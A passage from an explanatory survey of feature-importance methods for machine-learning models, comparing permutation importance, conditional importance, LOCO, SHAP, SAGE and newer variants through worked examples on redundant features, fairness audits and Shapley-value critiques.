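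When the data contain only some combinations of values, checking the full marginal effect for every row can miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose x1 and x2 are two players' choices in rock, paper, scissors. The model outputs 1 if the first player wins, −1 if the second wins and 0 for a draw. In the data, the players always make the same choice, and each choice is equally common.

Every prediction in the data is then 0. Redrawing x1 produces a win, a draw and a loss equally often, so the average is also 0. The full marginal effect of X1 is therefore 0 for every observed case, even though the model uses X1. The effect is 1 for rock against scissors, a combination that does not occur in the data.

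This can be fixed by first shuffling feature i across the rows, then computing its full marginal effect for the shuffled rows and averaging the squared effects. The result is the average variance of the ICE curves, which is also the term by which PFI differs from the full marginal risk-based effect. It is 2/3 for X1 in the rock, paper, scissors model, and 5, 0 and 1 for the three features in the small example. If the exact value is zero, the model ignores the feature for essentially all combinations of its observed values with the observed values of the other features.

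This test includes combinations that never occur together, because the model's behaviour there is still part of the function F.

### Redundant features under conditional masking

Conditional masking leaves out those combinations, so it cannot settle whether a model uses a redundant feature. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of

F(x) = (x1 + x2)/2,

where X1 and X2 are always equal. When both are 2, the prediction is 2. Someone who knows only x2 can infer x1, so hiding x1 leaves the average prediction at 2, and the full conditional effect of X1 is 0. The same is true at every value and for X2 as well. Yet the model uses both features: it outputs 0 when both are 0, and 1 when x1 is 2 and x2 is 0. If X1 has mean 0, its full marginal effect at the original input is 2 − 1 = 1.

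This model has the same conditional effects as the earlier models x1 and x2, so no conditional measure can show which features it uses. A full conditional effect of zero shows only that the other features can replace this one on the existing data.

If every combination of feature values is possible, a full conditional effect of exactly zero everywhere proves that the model does not use the feature. But the effect can be small even when the model uses the feature heavily, because strong correlation with other features shrinks it, as it did for the model x1 + x2.

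### Pure effects that cancel out

A partial dependence plot can be flat even when some ICE curves rise and others fall, as happens for X3 in the small example. If the feature has no interactions, a flat plot proves that the model does not use it, because the plot then has the same shape as the feature's own term in the model. The plot cannot show whether the feature has interactions, so the analyst also needs the ICE curves.

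The height of a flat plot can also show that the model uses a feature. If the model ignores a feature, the plot for that feature is flat at exactly the average prediction. For the earlier model F(x) = x1·x2, with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8, the average prediction is 0.8, but the plot for X1 is flat at 0. This difference alone proves that the model uses X1.

ALE plots can miss an interaction too. For F(x) = x1·x2 with independent features that average zero, the small changes cancel, so the ALE plot for X1 is flat. At a correlation of 0.8, the plot is the curve 0.4·x1², because cases with a high x1 usually have a high x2.

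Under conditional masking, a feature's pure effect can cancel out even when the model has no interactions. Let F(x) = 4·x1 − 5·x2, again with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8. Given x1, the average of X2 is 0.8·x1, so the average prediction is 4·x1 − 4·x1 = 0. The pure conditional effect of X1 is therefore zero at every value of X1, although X1 has a coefficient of 4.

### Credit for features that the model ignores

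A pure conditional effect can also be non-zero for a functionally irrelevant feature, as it was for X2 in the small example. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, explain why the usual axioms do not prevent this. Shapley values satisfy a "null" axiom, which gives zero to any player who never changes the value of a group. This axiom applies to the value function rather than the model, and under conditional masking a feature the model does not use can still change the value function.

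They therefore define a separate "functional null" property, which a method has if it gives a score of zero to every feature that F ignores. They present the property as a way to describe methods, not as a requirement, because some analysts want to credit indirect influence.

Conditional masking can give substantial scores to features a model ignores, so reading these scores as evidence of use can be a serious mistake. In a diabetes prediction task in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), a linear model ignored 7 of its 10 features, and baseline masking gave all seven a score of zero.

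Estimation error can also produce non-zero scores. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) tested SHAP on networks that classified handwritten digits. Some pixels had no connection to the rest of the network, so they could not affect the output. Of the pixels whose scores exceeded the paper's threshold for relevance, 57% had no connection when SHAP used 10,000 samples, 46% with 100,000 and 37% with a million.

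Sampling error is a more likely cause of these errors than the one the study gives, which is that SHAP treats the network as a black box. Under marginal masking, the exact Shapley value of an unconnected pixel is zero, and the errors became less common as the sample grew. Estimates of the full marginal effect avoid this problem because each comparison changes only one feature, so an unused feature always gives a difference of exactly zero.

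### Why prediction error does not settle the question

A risk-based effect can be zero even when the model uses the feature, if using it neither helped nor hurt. The full marginal effect was zero in the earlier example where the model's slope was twice the correct one, and PFI was zero for a noise feature that the model used. If the outcome is always a draw in the rock, paper, scissors example, the full marginal risk-based effect of X1 is zero but its PFI is 2/3.

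The choice of loss can also hide a model's use of a feature. Suppose a feature moves a predicted probability between 0.7 and 0.9. If the loss counts only wrong classifications, with a cutoff of 0.5, shuffling the feature never changes the loss, so PFI is zero.

With squared loss and the best possible model, a PFI of zero proves that the feature is irrelevant over the range of observed values. Few analysts can be sure their model is that good, so it is safer to shuffle the feature and compare the new predictions with the old ones, ignoring the outcomes. If the average squared difference is exactly zero across all possible shuffles, the model does not use the feature within that range.

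Among the risk-based measures, PFI, CFI, both full effects and the pure marginal effect are exactly zero for a feature that the model ignores, so a non-zero exact value of any of them proves that the model uses the feature. The pure conditional effect can be non-zero even for a feature that the model ignores.

### Ten simulated cases

Raskutti and colleagues tested how well common methods distinguish different kinds of irrelevance. They simulated ten mechanisms, each with six features of interest and twelve pure noise features, and generated seven data sets at each of the sample sizes 50, 500 and 5,000. They mostly gave methods that explain a given model the true formula instead of a fitted model, so they knew exactly which features F used.

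The table shows how they classified the features of interest. The last two columns concern the features' relationship with the outcome, which can differ from how the model uses them.

| Mechanism | Features in question | Does F use them? | Related to the outcome on their own? | Informative once the others are known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All six | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quadratic | All six | Yes | Yes | Yes |
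| Products of pairs | All six | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Products of signs | All six | Yes | No | Yes |
| Noisy copies | The copies | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden causes | All six | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal chains | All but the last link | No | Yes | No |
| Redundant pairs | One of each pair | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Squared copies | The squares | No | Yes | No |
| Changing spread | Features that affect only the outcome's variance | No | Yes | Yes |

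The redundant pairs are a noisy version of the example (x1 + x2)/2. The formula averages two nearly identical features and multiplies the result by 3, so each has a slope of 1.5. Shuffling the first feature of a pair raises the expected squared error by 2 × 1.5² = 4.5. Training a new model without that feature barely raises the error, because its partner supplies nearly the same information.

The methods split in the same way. Four gave high importance to both members of each pair: permutation importance, integrated gradients (the path method described above), the variance of the partial dependence plot, and a measure based on the splits in a fitted decision tree. A lasso gave one member of each pair a coefficient of zero. Leave-one-covariate-out, which retrains the model without a feature, gave both members scores about as small as the estimation errors for the noise features, so it effectively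 missed all six features of interest.

The high scores correctly show that F uses both members. The low scores instead measure whether the outcome can be predicted without the feature. An analyst who took them as evidence about F would conclude that it used none of the six features that determine its output.

In the causal chains, each feature is a noisy copy of the one before it, and F uses only the last. SAGE still gave the earlier features more importance than any other method did. It averages over many sets of known features, and an earlier feature helps predict the outcome when the later ones are hidden. A pure conditional effect gives an unused feature the same kind of credit.

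The variance of the partial dependence plot did well on the products of pairs, which seems to contradict the theory, since the exact plots are flat there. This is probably because Raskutti and colleagues scored the share of total importance that went to irrelevant features, not its absolute size. In a sample of 500, a feature's average is typically about 0.04 away from zero, which gives its partner's plot a slight slope. The noise features had exactly flat plots because the true formula doesn't include them, so even these slight slopes were enough to identify the right features. A fitted model usually makes some use of noise features, so this success might not carry over.

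### Does a model use a protected attribute?

The distinction between use and association matters when people check a model for discrimination. A full marginal effect of zero at every combination of values establishes that F does not use the applicant's group. Whether average predictions differ between groups depends on the model's output on a population, and they do not differ exactly when the pure conditional effect of group is zero for every group.

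Suppose a lender serves two equally large groups, A and B, in two districts. Three-quarters of group A live in the first district, and three-quarters of group B live in the second. One model uses only the district and gives a score of 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second, so group A averages 0.7 and group B averages 0.5. A second model starts from the same scores but subtracts 0.1 for members of group A and adds 0.1 for members of group B, so both groups average 0.6.

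| Model | Full marginal effect of group (A, B) | Pure conditional effect of group (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| District only | 0, 0 | +0.1, −0.1 |
| District and group | −0.1, +0.1 | 0, 0 |

The first model ignores group but gives the groups different average scores, while the second makes the averages equal by using group. Neither measure can replace the other, so an auditor has to decide whether what matters is the model's use of group or the difference in average scores.

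*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this disagreement the "indirect influence" debate and mentions redlining, in which lenders used neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

A full conditional effect of zero is poor evidence that a model ignores group. If each district contained only one group, district would determine group, and the effect would be zero even for a model that used group directly.

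Equal averages are also a weaker condition than demographic parity, a fairness criterion that requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in each group. Everyone in one group could score 0.6 while half of the other group scored 0.2 and half scored 1. Both groups would average 0.6, but a lender who approved scores above 0.7 would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second.

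A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Belonging to another group might also have changed where they lived or what they earned. The full marginal effect leaves out such changes, because it is measured by changing only the "group" feature and keeping the person's other features as they are.

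## Which measures can show whether a feature tells us about the outcome?

Scientists often fit a model to learn about the world that produced the data. A doctor, for example, may want to know whether a biomarker is related to a disease. Showing that a model uses the biomarker is not enough, because a model can use a feature unrelated to the outcome and ignore one that is closely related to it.

### Two kinds of association

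A feature is associated with the outcome on its own if knowing the feature changes the distribution of the outcome. It is associated with the outcome given the other features if knowing it still changes that distribution when we already know all the others. Ewald and colleagues give two examples showing that neither kind of association implies the other.

In the earlier XOR example, the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two independent, evenly split yes-or-no features is 1. If we know only X1, the chance that the outcome is 1 is still one half, but if we know both features, we know the outcome. In the noisy-copy example, the outcome equals X1, and X2 is X1 plus a little noise. X2 predicts the outcome well on its own but adds nothing once we know X1.

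The table gives exact values for the best possible model under squared loss, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in the copy.

| Feature | Associated on its own? | Associated given the other? | Pure conditional effect | CFI | PFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, either feature | No | Yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The original, X1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.02 | 2 |
| The noisy copy, X2 | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

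No single score can detect both marginal and conditional association, because an XOR feature would need a score of zero for the first and a non-zero score for the second. An analyst may also want to know whether a feature is associated with the outcome given a chosen set of features, for example whether an expensive test adds anything to three cheap ones. Relative feature importance measures this by redrawing the feature's values given only the chosen set.

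Neither kind of association is causal. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X determines M, and M determines the outcome. X adds no information about the outcome once M is known, but changing X would change the outcome. But if an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, the feature on its own is associated with the outcome exactly when it has a causal effect.

### What each measure can prove

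Ewald and colleagues worked out what follows when each measure is zero or non-zero. In the table, "best model" means the model with the lowest possible expected loss, under either squared error or cross-entropy.

| Measure | Kind of association | Needed for a non-zero value to prove it | Needed for zero to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure conditional | On its own | Best model | Best model under cross-entropy |
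| Pure marginal | On its own | Best model, and a feature independent of the others | The same, under cross-entropy |
| PFI | On its own | A feature independent of the others given the outcome | Best model under cross-entropy, and a feature independent of the others both overall and given the outcome |
| CFI | Given the others | Nothing | Best model under cross-entropy |
| Full conditional | Given the others | Best model | Best model under cross-entropy |
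| LOCO | Given the others | Best models with and without the feature | The same, under cross-entropy |

LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) is the retraining method from the bicycle example.

CFI stands out because a non-zero value proves, for any model, however bad, that the feature adds information about the outcome beyond the other features. CFI redraws the feature from its distribution given the others. If the feature adds no such information, redrawing it leaves the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged, so the expected loss stays the same and CFI is zero.

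The full conditional effect lacks this guarantee. As we saw, a useless noise term c·z in the model gives z a full effect of −c². With a convex loss, however, a positive value proves that a feature is associated with the outcome given the other features, even if the model is poor. If a feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the others, its variation only adds noise to the predictions. Averaging out that noise never increases the expected loss, so the feature's full conditional effect is zero or negative. By the same reasoning, a positive pure conditional effect proves that a feature is associated with the outcome on its own.

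LOCO depends more heavily on the choice of model. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, X1 is uniform between −1 and 1, X2 is the square of X1, and the outcome equals X2. X1 determines X2, so X2 adds no information about the outcome once X1 is known. But a linear regression without X2 cannot represent the square of X1, and its expected squared error rises from 0 to 0.089, the whole variance of the outcome. LOCO therefore gives X2 a high score, while CFI gives it zero because X2 can only take its actual value once X1 is fixed.

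PFI can be relied on to detect association with the outcome only if the features are independent given the outcome. Overall independence is not enough, as XOR shows. Its two features are independent overall, but once the outcome is known, each one reveals the other. Features that help determine the same outcome usually become dependent once it is known, so the assumption rarely holds.

### Importance without any association

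When features are dependent, PFI can be positive even for a feature that tells us nothing about the outcome. In the earlier example, the model is F(x) = x1 − x2, X1 and X2 are always equal, and the outcome Y is unrelated to them. The model predicts 0 for every real case, which is the best possible prediction. But when X1 and Y are standard normal, X1 has a PFI of 2, because x1 and x2 no longer cancel once X1 is shuffled.

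To compute CFI, the analyst redraws X1 given x2. The only possible value is x2, so the prediction stays at 0 and CFI is 0.

| Measure of X1 | Value |
|---|---|
| PFI | 2 |
| Full marginal | 1 |
| Pure marginal | −1 |
| CFI, pure conditional and full conditional | 0 |

All three measures that break the link between X1 and X2 are non-zero, although X1 has neither kind of association with the outcome. The only warning is that the pure marginal effect is negative. Unlike a positive PFI, a positive pure marginal effect would prove association for the best possible model, even with dependent features, because no function of an unrelated feature can predict better than the best constant guess.

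### Effects on the spread of the outcome

Under squared loss, the best prediction is the average outcome. A feature that changes only how widely outcomes vary around that average does not improve the prediction, so a score of zero does not rule out an association between the feature and the outcome.

X3 in the small example has this property. The outcome is 2·x1 + x1·x3 plus noise, and its average is 0 whatever x3 is, so the pure conditional effect of X3 is zero. But if the noise has a variance of 1, the variance of the outcome is 10 when x3 is 1 and 1 when x3 is −2. X3 on its own is therefore associated with the outcome, but squared loss does not detect this association.

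Ewald and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the outcome has mean x2 and X1 affects only its spread. The best possible model under squared loss is F(x) = x2. This model does not use X1, so the PFI and CFI of X1 are both zero, although X1 has both kinds of association with the outcome.

A loss that scores the whole predicted distribution avoids this problem. Cross-entropy is one such loss, which is why it appears throughout the last column of the table of assumptions. Raskutti and colleagues prove a general version for any loss that only the true distribution minimises. For a yes-or-no outcome, squared error on the predicted probability is enough, because the average outcome is the probability of a yes, which determines the whole distribution.

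### Five simulated features

Ewald and colleagues tested their results on simulated data with five features. X1, X3 and X5 were independent and standard normal. X2 was a near-perfect copy of X1, with noise of standard deviation 0.001, and X4 was a rougher copy of X3, with noise of 0.1. The outcome was X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus a little noise. For a model that has learned this formula exactly, the measures would be:

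| Feature | Associated on its own? | Associated given the others? | Pure conditional effect | PFI | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X3 | Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X4 | Yes | Yes | 1.01 | 4.04 | 0.04 |
| X5 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 4.02 | 4.02 |

The researchers fitted a random forest and the linear model described earlier, which includes products of features. Both explained more than 99% of the variation in test data. The pure conditional effect correctly picked out X3, X4 and X5, while CFI, LOCO and the full conditional effect picked out only X5.

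Ewald and colleagues count this last result as correct, because they list X5 as the only feature associated with the outcome given the others. But the outcome depends directly on X4, and X3 is an imperfect substitute for it, so X4 still adds some information. Its CFI is only 1% of X5's, too small to notice on a chart scaled to the largest bar. A conditional measure can therefore make a feature look irrelevant even though the outcome depends directly on it, if the data include a good copy of that feature.

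PFI identified X4 and X5 but missed X3, which on its own is also associated with the outcome. Because the linear model contained the terms 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2, PFI also assigned importance to X1 and X2 for that model, although neither is associated with the outcome.

### Bicycle rentals

The data scientist with the bicycle records wanted to know why PFI and LOCO ranked her features differently, and what she could conclude about rentals. Ewald and colleagues answer that LOCO is non-zero only for features associated with rentals given the others. They conclude that at least weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday are associated in this way. This list does not quite match their introduction, where humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 are among the top six for both methods. They add that the features PFI ranks highest may merely share information with other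 features.

This conclusion assumes that the forests with and without each feature are the best possible models, and nobody can confirm that for a forest that explains 90% of the variation. Estimated scores are also almost never exactly zero, so she would need a statistical test before calling a small score non-zero.

The results concern only whether a score is zero, so they cannot show which ranking is right or which feature matters most. LOCO and PFI can rank features differently even when both work perfectly, because LOCO discounts whatever the other features can replace and PFI does not.

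### Should importance be zero when a feature adds nothing?

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a "minimal axiom" for any measure of importance: a feature's importance should be zero if and only if the feature and the outcome are independent given all the other features. This would connect importance scores to variable selection, the search for the smallest set of features that contains all the available information about the outcome. Statisticians already have tests for this kind of independence, with guarantees on the rate of false discoveries.

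The proposal assumes that the outcome is either a function of the features plus independent noise, or a yes-or-no outcome whose probability depends on the features. This excludes features that affect only the spread of the outcome. The proposal also assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others. Under these assumptions, a feature adds nothing if and only if the best possible model does not use it.

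Reyero Lobo and colleagues use that equivalence to argue that, for the best possible model, PFI detects association given the other features, whereas Ewald and colleagues classify it as a measure of association on its own. The best model uses a feature exactly when the feature adds something to the others, so shuffling raises the loss for those features and leaves it unchanged for the rest. The first table in this section fits this account, since PFI is 0 for the noisy copy and 0.5 for the XOR features. Ewald and colleagues give assumptions under which a zero PFI rules out association on its own, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that under the same assumptions it also rules out association given the others.

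Their argument is correct for the best possible model, so the remaining question is how closely fitted models resemble it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues computed PFI for about a dozen types of model on eight kinds of simulated data, most with correlations of up to 0.9. Features that added nothing scored close to zero, except that neural networks and nearest-neighbour models gave them small positive scores in some highly correlated settings. In a reanalysis of the bicycle data, the year had no importance according to PFI but some according to the pure conditional effect. Since the year might really matter, they added an artificial feature that was correlated with the others but carried no further information, and its PFI was also zero.

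They regard the terms 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2 in the simulation by Ewald and colleagues as an estimation error caused by near-identical features. They are right, but such errors can be very hard to remove. With 7,000 training cases and features this similar, the standard error of each coefficient is about 1.2, so an estimate of 0.36 is unremarkable. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 100 million cases. The model's accuracy on test data did not reveal the problem. When features are strongly correlated, a non-zero CFI is therefore much better evidence than a non-zero PFI that a feature tells us about the outcome, provided the analyst can redraw the feature realistically.

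Reyero Lobo and colleagues also state that the pure marginal effect satisfies their axiom. Their proof shows only that the effect is zero for a feature that adds nothing. In the small example, X3 has a pure marginal effect of zero but improves the predictions of anyone who knows x1, so the converse is false.

### The case for crediting correlated features

In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) argue that the minimal axiom suits variable selection but not interpretation. When two features are always equal, CFI and LOCO are zero for both, however strongly the outcome depends on them. Someone who reads each feature's score separately might conclude that neither feature is related to the outcome.

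Their example of two sensors shows why this could matter in practice. Both sensors measure the same signal, which has a variance of 1 and determines the outcome apart from some noise. If each sensor's measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, either sensor alone accounts for 0.99 of the signal's variance, but adding it to the other accounts for only 0.005 more. An engineer who looked only at the 0.005 might remove one sensor. If the remaining sensor's error later grew to a standard deviation of 10, adding the removed one back would account for 0.98 more.

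The second sensor's pure conditional effect stays at 0.99, so this example supports an existing measure. Du and colleagues propose a new one, disentangled feature importance (DFI). It first transforms the correlated features into the same number of independent ones, changing the values as little as possible. It then computes the full effect of each independent feature and distributes this effect among the original features according to how strongly each varies with the independent one.

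For example, suppose F(x) = 5·x1, where X1 and X2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. The independent features have full effects of 20 and 5. X1 receives 80% of the first effect and 20% of the second, for a total of 17, and X2 receives the remaining 8.

| Feature | Full conditional | Pure conditional | DFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 9 | 25 | 17 |
| X2 | 0 | 16 | 8 |

The DFI scores add up to the variance of the predictions, which is 25 here, as they do for any linear model with standardised normal features. The full effects add up to less than 25 and the pure effects to more. When the transformed model has interactions, the scores of the independent features add up to more than the variance of its predictions.

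The drawback is that X2 gets a score of 8 although it adds no information beyond X1. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that DFI can therefore lead to many false discoveries. Du and colleagues accept that DFI is not a criterion for choosing variables and present it as a way to explain a fixed predictor.

DFI is not a reliable sign of association on its own either. Suppose all variables are normally distributed, the outcome is X1 plus noise, X2 has a correlation of 0.6 with both X1 and X3, and X1 and X3 are independent. X3 is then not associated with the outcome, either on its own or given the other features. DFI still attributes about 2% of the variance of the predictions to X3, because X3 is correlated with X2, which is correlated with X1. The pure and full conditional effects of X3 are both zero.

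## Where do Shapley values fit?

The pure effect measures a feature's contribution when no other feature is known, and the full effect measures it when all the others are known. The Shapley value averages over these two cases and all the cases in between. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide joint winnings among the players in a game. To apply it to a model, an analyst reveals the features one at a time and records how much the value function changes when feature i becomes known. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders of the features.

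With d features, feature i comes first in 1/d of the orders and last in another 1/d. The pure and full effects therefore have two-thirds of the weight in the average when there are three features, but only a tenth when there are 20.

### Splitting the joint terms

In terms of the Möbius transform m, the Shapley value of feature i is

m(i) + the sum of m(S)/|S| over every larger set S that contains i.

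The Shapley value splits each joint term equally among the features involved. Fumagalli and colleagues call it a partial effect because the pure effect leaves these terms out and the full effect counts them whole. In their model x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, with every feature equal to 1, X1 and X2 each get 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, and X3 gets 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. These add up to the prediction of 5, whereas the pure effects added up to 3 and the full effects to 8.

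If no joint term involves more than two features, the Shapley value lies exactly halfway between the pure and full effects.

### SHAP and SAGE

The familiar Shapley methods differ in their masking and in what they explain:

| Quantity explained | Marginal masking | Conditional masking |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
| Expected loss | Marginal SAGE | Conditional SAGE |

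Fumagalli and colleagues note that SAGE, like SHAP, uses conditional masking in its definition and marginal masking in practice. A version called Shapley effects divides the variance of the predictions among the features.

### The axioms

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for every value function:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(all) − v(none).
- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores.
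- **Null player:** a feature that never changes the value of any set gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores.

The main practical attraction of Shapley values is efficiency. Aas and colleagues explain that the scores for a single prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. A bank could use them to account for the whole gap between an applicant's predicted risk and the average predicted risk. Pure and full effects can leave part of the gap unexplained or count part of it twice.

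The small example, F(x) = 2·x1 + x1·x3 with a correlation of 0.8 between X1 and X2, shows the difference. At the input where all three features equal 1, the prediction is 3 and the average is 0:

| Measure | X1 | X2 | X3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure marginal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Marginal Shapley | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Full marginal | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Pure conditional | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
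| Conditional Shapley | 1.43 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 3 |
| Full conditional | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |

Only the Shapley rows add up to 3 (the conditional values do so before rounding). Under marginal masking, the only joint term, x1·x3, equals 1, and the Shapley values split it equally between X1 and X3.

Under conditional masking, X2 gets a Shapley value of 0.93 although the model ignores it. X2 adds nothing once x1 is known, but it comes before X1 in three of the six orders. In two of these it comes first and raises the average prediction by 1.6. In the third it follows X3 and raises the average prediction by 2.4. Its mean contribution over all six orders is (1.6 + 1.6 + 2.4)/6 = 0.93. X3 also gains slightly, because it becomes useful as soon as x2 provides some information about x1.

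For the expected squared error, the marginal SAGE values are 4.5, 0 and 0.5, and the conditional ones are about 3.01, 1.39 and 0.61. Each set adds up to 5, the amount by which the model reduces the error.

### A score of zero can come from cancellation

Under the null player axiom, a feature that never contributes gets a Shapley value of zero. The converse doesn't hold, because a feature's positive contributions to some sets can cancel its negative contributions to others.

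In the small decision tree from Létoffé and colleagues discussed earlier, the prediction is 1 whenever x1 is 1, and the average prediction is 0.75. When both features equal 1, learning x1 first raises the average prediction from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after x2 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so x1 gets a Shapley value of 0. x2 gets 0.25, although changing it cannot alter this prediction. In a three-feature tree from the same paper, the feature that determines the prediction by itself also gets 0, while another that cannot change the prediction gets −0.5.

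*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already shown that such cases exist and concluded that we should expect Shapley values to mislead decision makers. The examples don't fully support that conclusion, because they don't show how often cancellation happens in real models. Raskutti and colleagues, who discuss the same problem for causal Shapley values, are careful not to claim that it is common. Anyone worried about cancellation in the first tree could report the pure and full effects of X1, which are +0.25 and −0.25.

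Cancellation cannot happen with conditional SAGE if the model is the best possible one, because extra information then never increases the expected loss.

### Credit from parts of the model that a case never reaches

Much of the criticism of Shapley values concerns correlated features. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, a NeurIPS conference paper, argue that Shapley values for single predictions mislead even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Their example is a model that switches between two formulas:

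F(x) = a1·x1 + a2·x2 if x6 is negative, and a3·x3 + a4·x4 if x6 is positive.

When x6 is negative, the prediction depends on x1 and x2 but not on x3 or x4. Yet Amoukou and Brunel show that the Shapley value of X3 is proportional to a3·(x3 − its mean) times the probability that x6 is positive. X3 gets this credit because in some orders x3 is revealed before x6, when x6 could still be positive.

Suppose all four coefficients are 1, X1 to X4 have mean 0, and X6 is equally likely to be positive or negative. For a case with x1 = x2 = x3 = 1, x4 = 0 and a negative x6, the prediction is 2 and the effects are:

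| Feature | Pure | Shapley | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| X3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| X4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

X3 gets as much credit as X6, the feature that determines which formula applies. The full effect of X3 is 0, as Amoukou and Brunel think it should be, so their objection is really to mixing in the pure effect.

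They state the principle more broadly: a method should give no credit to a feature that neither influences the output nor depends on features that do. When features are independent, Shapley values satisfy this principle for the model as a whole. For example, a feature X5 that appears in neither formula would get exactly zero credit. The credit given to X3 breaks the principle only if "influences the output" means the output for this one case.

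Their alternative, R-LOCO, trains models with and without each feature and records how much each case's loss changes. It then groups cases with similar changes and gives each case the average scores of its group. This keeps cases with a positive x6 from affecting the scores of the others, if the grouping separates them. But R-LOCO needs the true outcomes, and it explains prediction error instead of the prediction.

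### Credit for redundant features

Another objection is that a feature can get credit even if it adds nothing to the others. In an example from Reyero Lobo and colleagues, the outcome is proportional to one feature, and a second feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the first. SAGE gave the second feature a positive score. The exact conditional value is 18% of the total, half of the feature's pure effect of 36%. Selecting features with SAGE could therefore produce false discoveries.

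Efficiency also makes a feature's score depend on how many similar features the data set contains. If the outcome depends on one measurement and the data set has ten identical copies of it, conditional Shapley values give each copy a tenth of the credit. An important measurement can therefore rank lower because the data set includes it several times. Reyero Lobo and colleagues, citing *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that requiring scores to add up may be undesirable when features are correlated or interact.

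Defenders of Shapley values see the sharing of credit as an advantage. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the model is x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 and all three features equal 1. If X2 and X3 have correlation ρ and X1 is independent of both, the exact conditional Shapley values are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, the values for X2 and X3 approach 2.5, while their full conditional effects shrink to zero. Someone looking for genes to test in the laboratory would rather see two candidates with equal scores than two zeros.

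Chen and colleagues argue that marginal and conditional masking suit different purposes, in reply to critics who treat the choice between them as a fatal flaw. In the small example, marginal masking removes the credit for X2. It does not help with cancellation or with the model that switches formulas, because both problems occur even with independent features, where the two kinds of masking give the same result.

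### What does the number mean?

Amoukou and Brunel ask what we can learn from a Shapley value about a feature's contribution to a specific prediction. They contrast it with Shapley effects, which we can read as percentages of the variance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues summarise a similar objection from Verdinelli and Wasserman, that the size of a Shapley value corresponds to nothing tangible.

A feature's Shapley value is exactly the expected change when that feature becomes known, if the features are revealed in a random order. But few people want to know this average over every possible set of known features. An applicant may ask what would happen if her income were different, and a doctor may ask whether a test is worth adding to the others.

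Averaging can also hide a difference between the pure and full effects. In the film-review experiment, Fumagalli and colleagues found a positive Shapley value for the word "but", although its pure and full effects had opposite signs.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. This is a good reply to the claim that Shapley values are simply wrong. They are the natural choice for dividing a total among features, but the axioms do not make them suitable for other purposes.

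Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, also defend the Shapley value, although they are among the strongest critics of SHAP. They blame SHAP's value function, which averages predictions, and propose one based on whether the known features guarantee the prediction. If a set of features has a value of 1 when it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, then in the first tree above X1 gets a Shapley value of 1 and X2 gets 0, which removes the cancellation.

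However, such a value function ignores the size of each effect. In the small example, guaranteeing a prediction of exactly 3 requires both x1 and x3, so X1 and X3 would get 0.5 each, although X1 accounts for most of the effect on the prediction.

### MinShap: taking the minimum

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) keeps the value function but changes how the contributions are combined. To find features that are not redundant, it takes a feature's smallest contribution over all orders instead of the average. The value of a set of features is the best predictive performance a model can achieve with them.

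They illustrate the idea with a chain in which X1 determines X2, X2 determines X3, and X3 determines the outcome, with independent noise of variance 1 at each step. The contributions to explained variance are:

| Order | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
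| **Average (Shapley)** | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| **Minimum (MinShap)** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

MinShap correctly leaves only X3, since the other two features add nothing once x3 is known.

MinShap relies on null monotonicity, which means that a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. Under this condition, the minimum is zero exactly when the full effect is zero. An analyst could then compute the full effect directly, so the benefit of MinShap is statistical. A redundant feature might appear useful in one noisy comparison but is less likely to appear useful in all of them.

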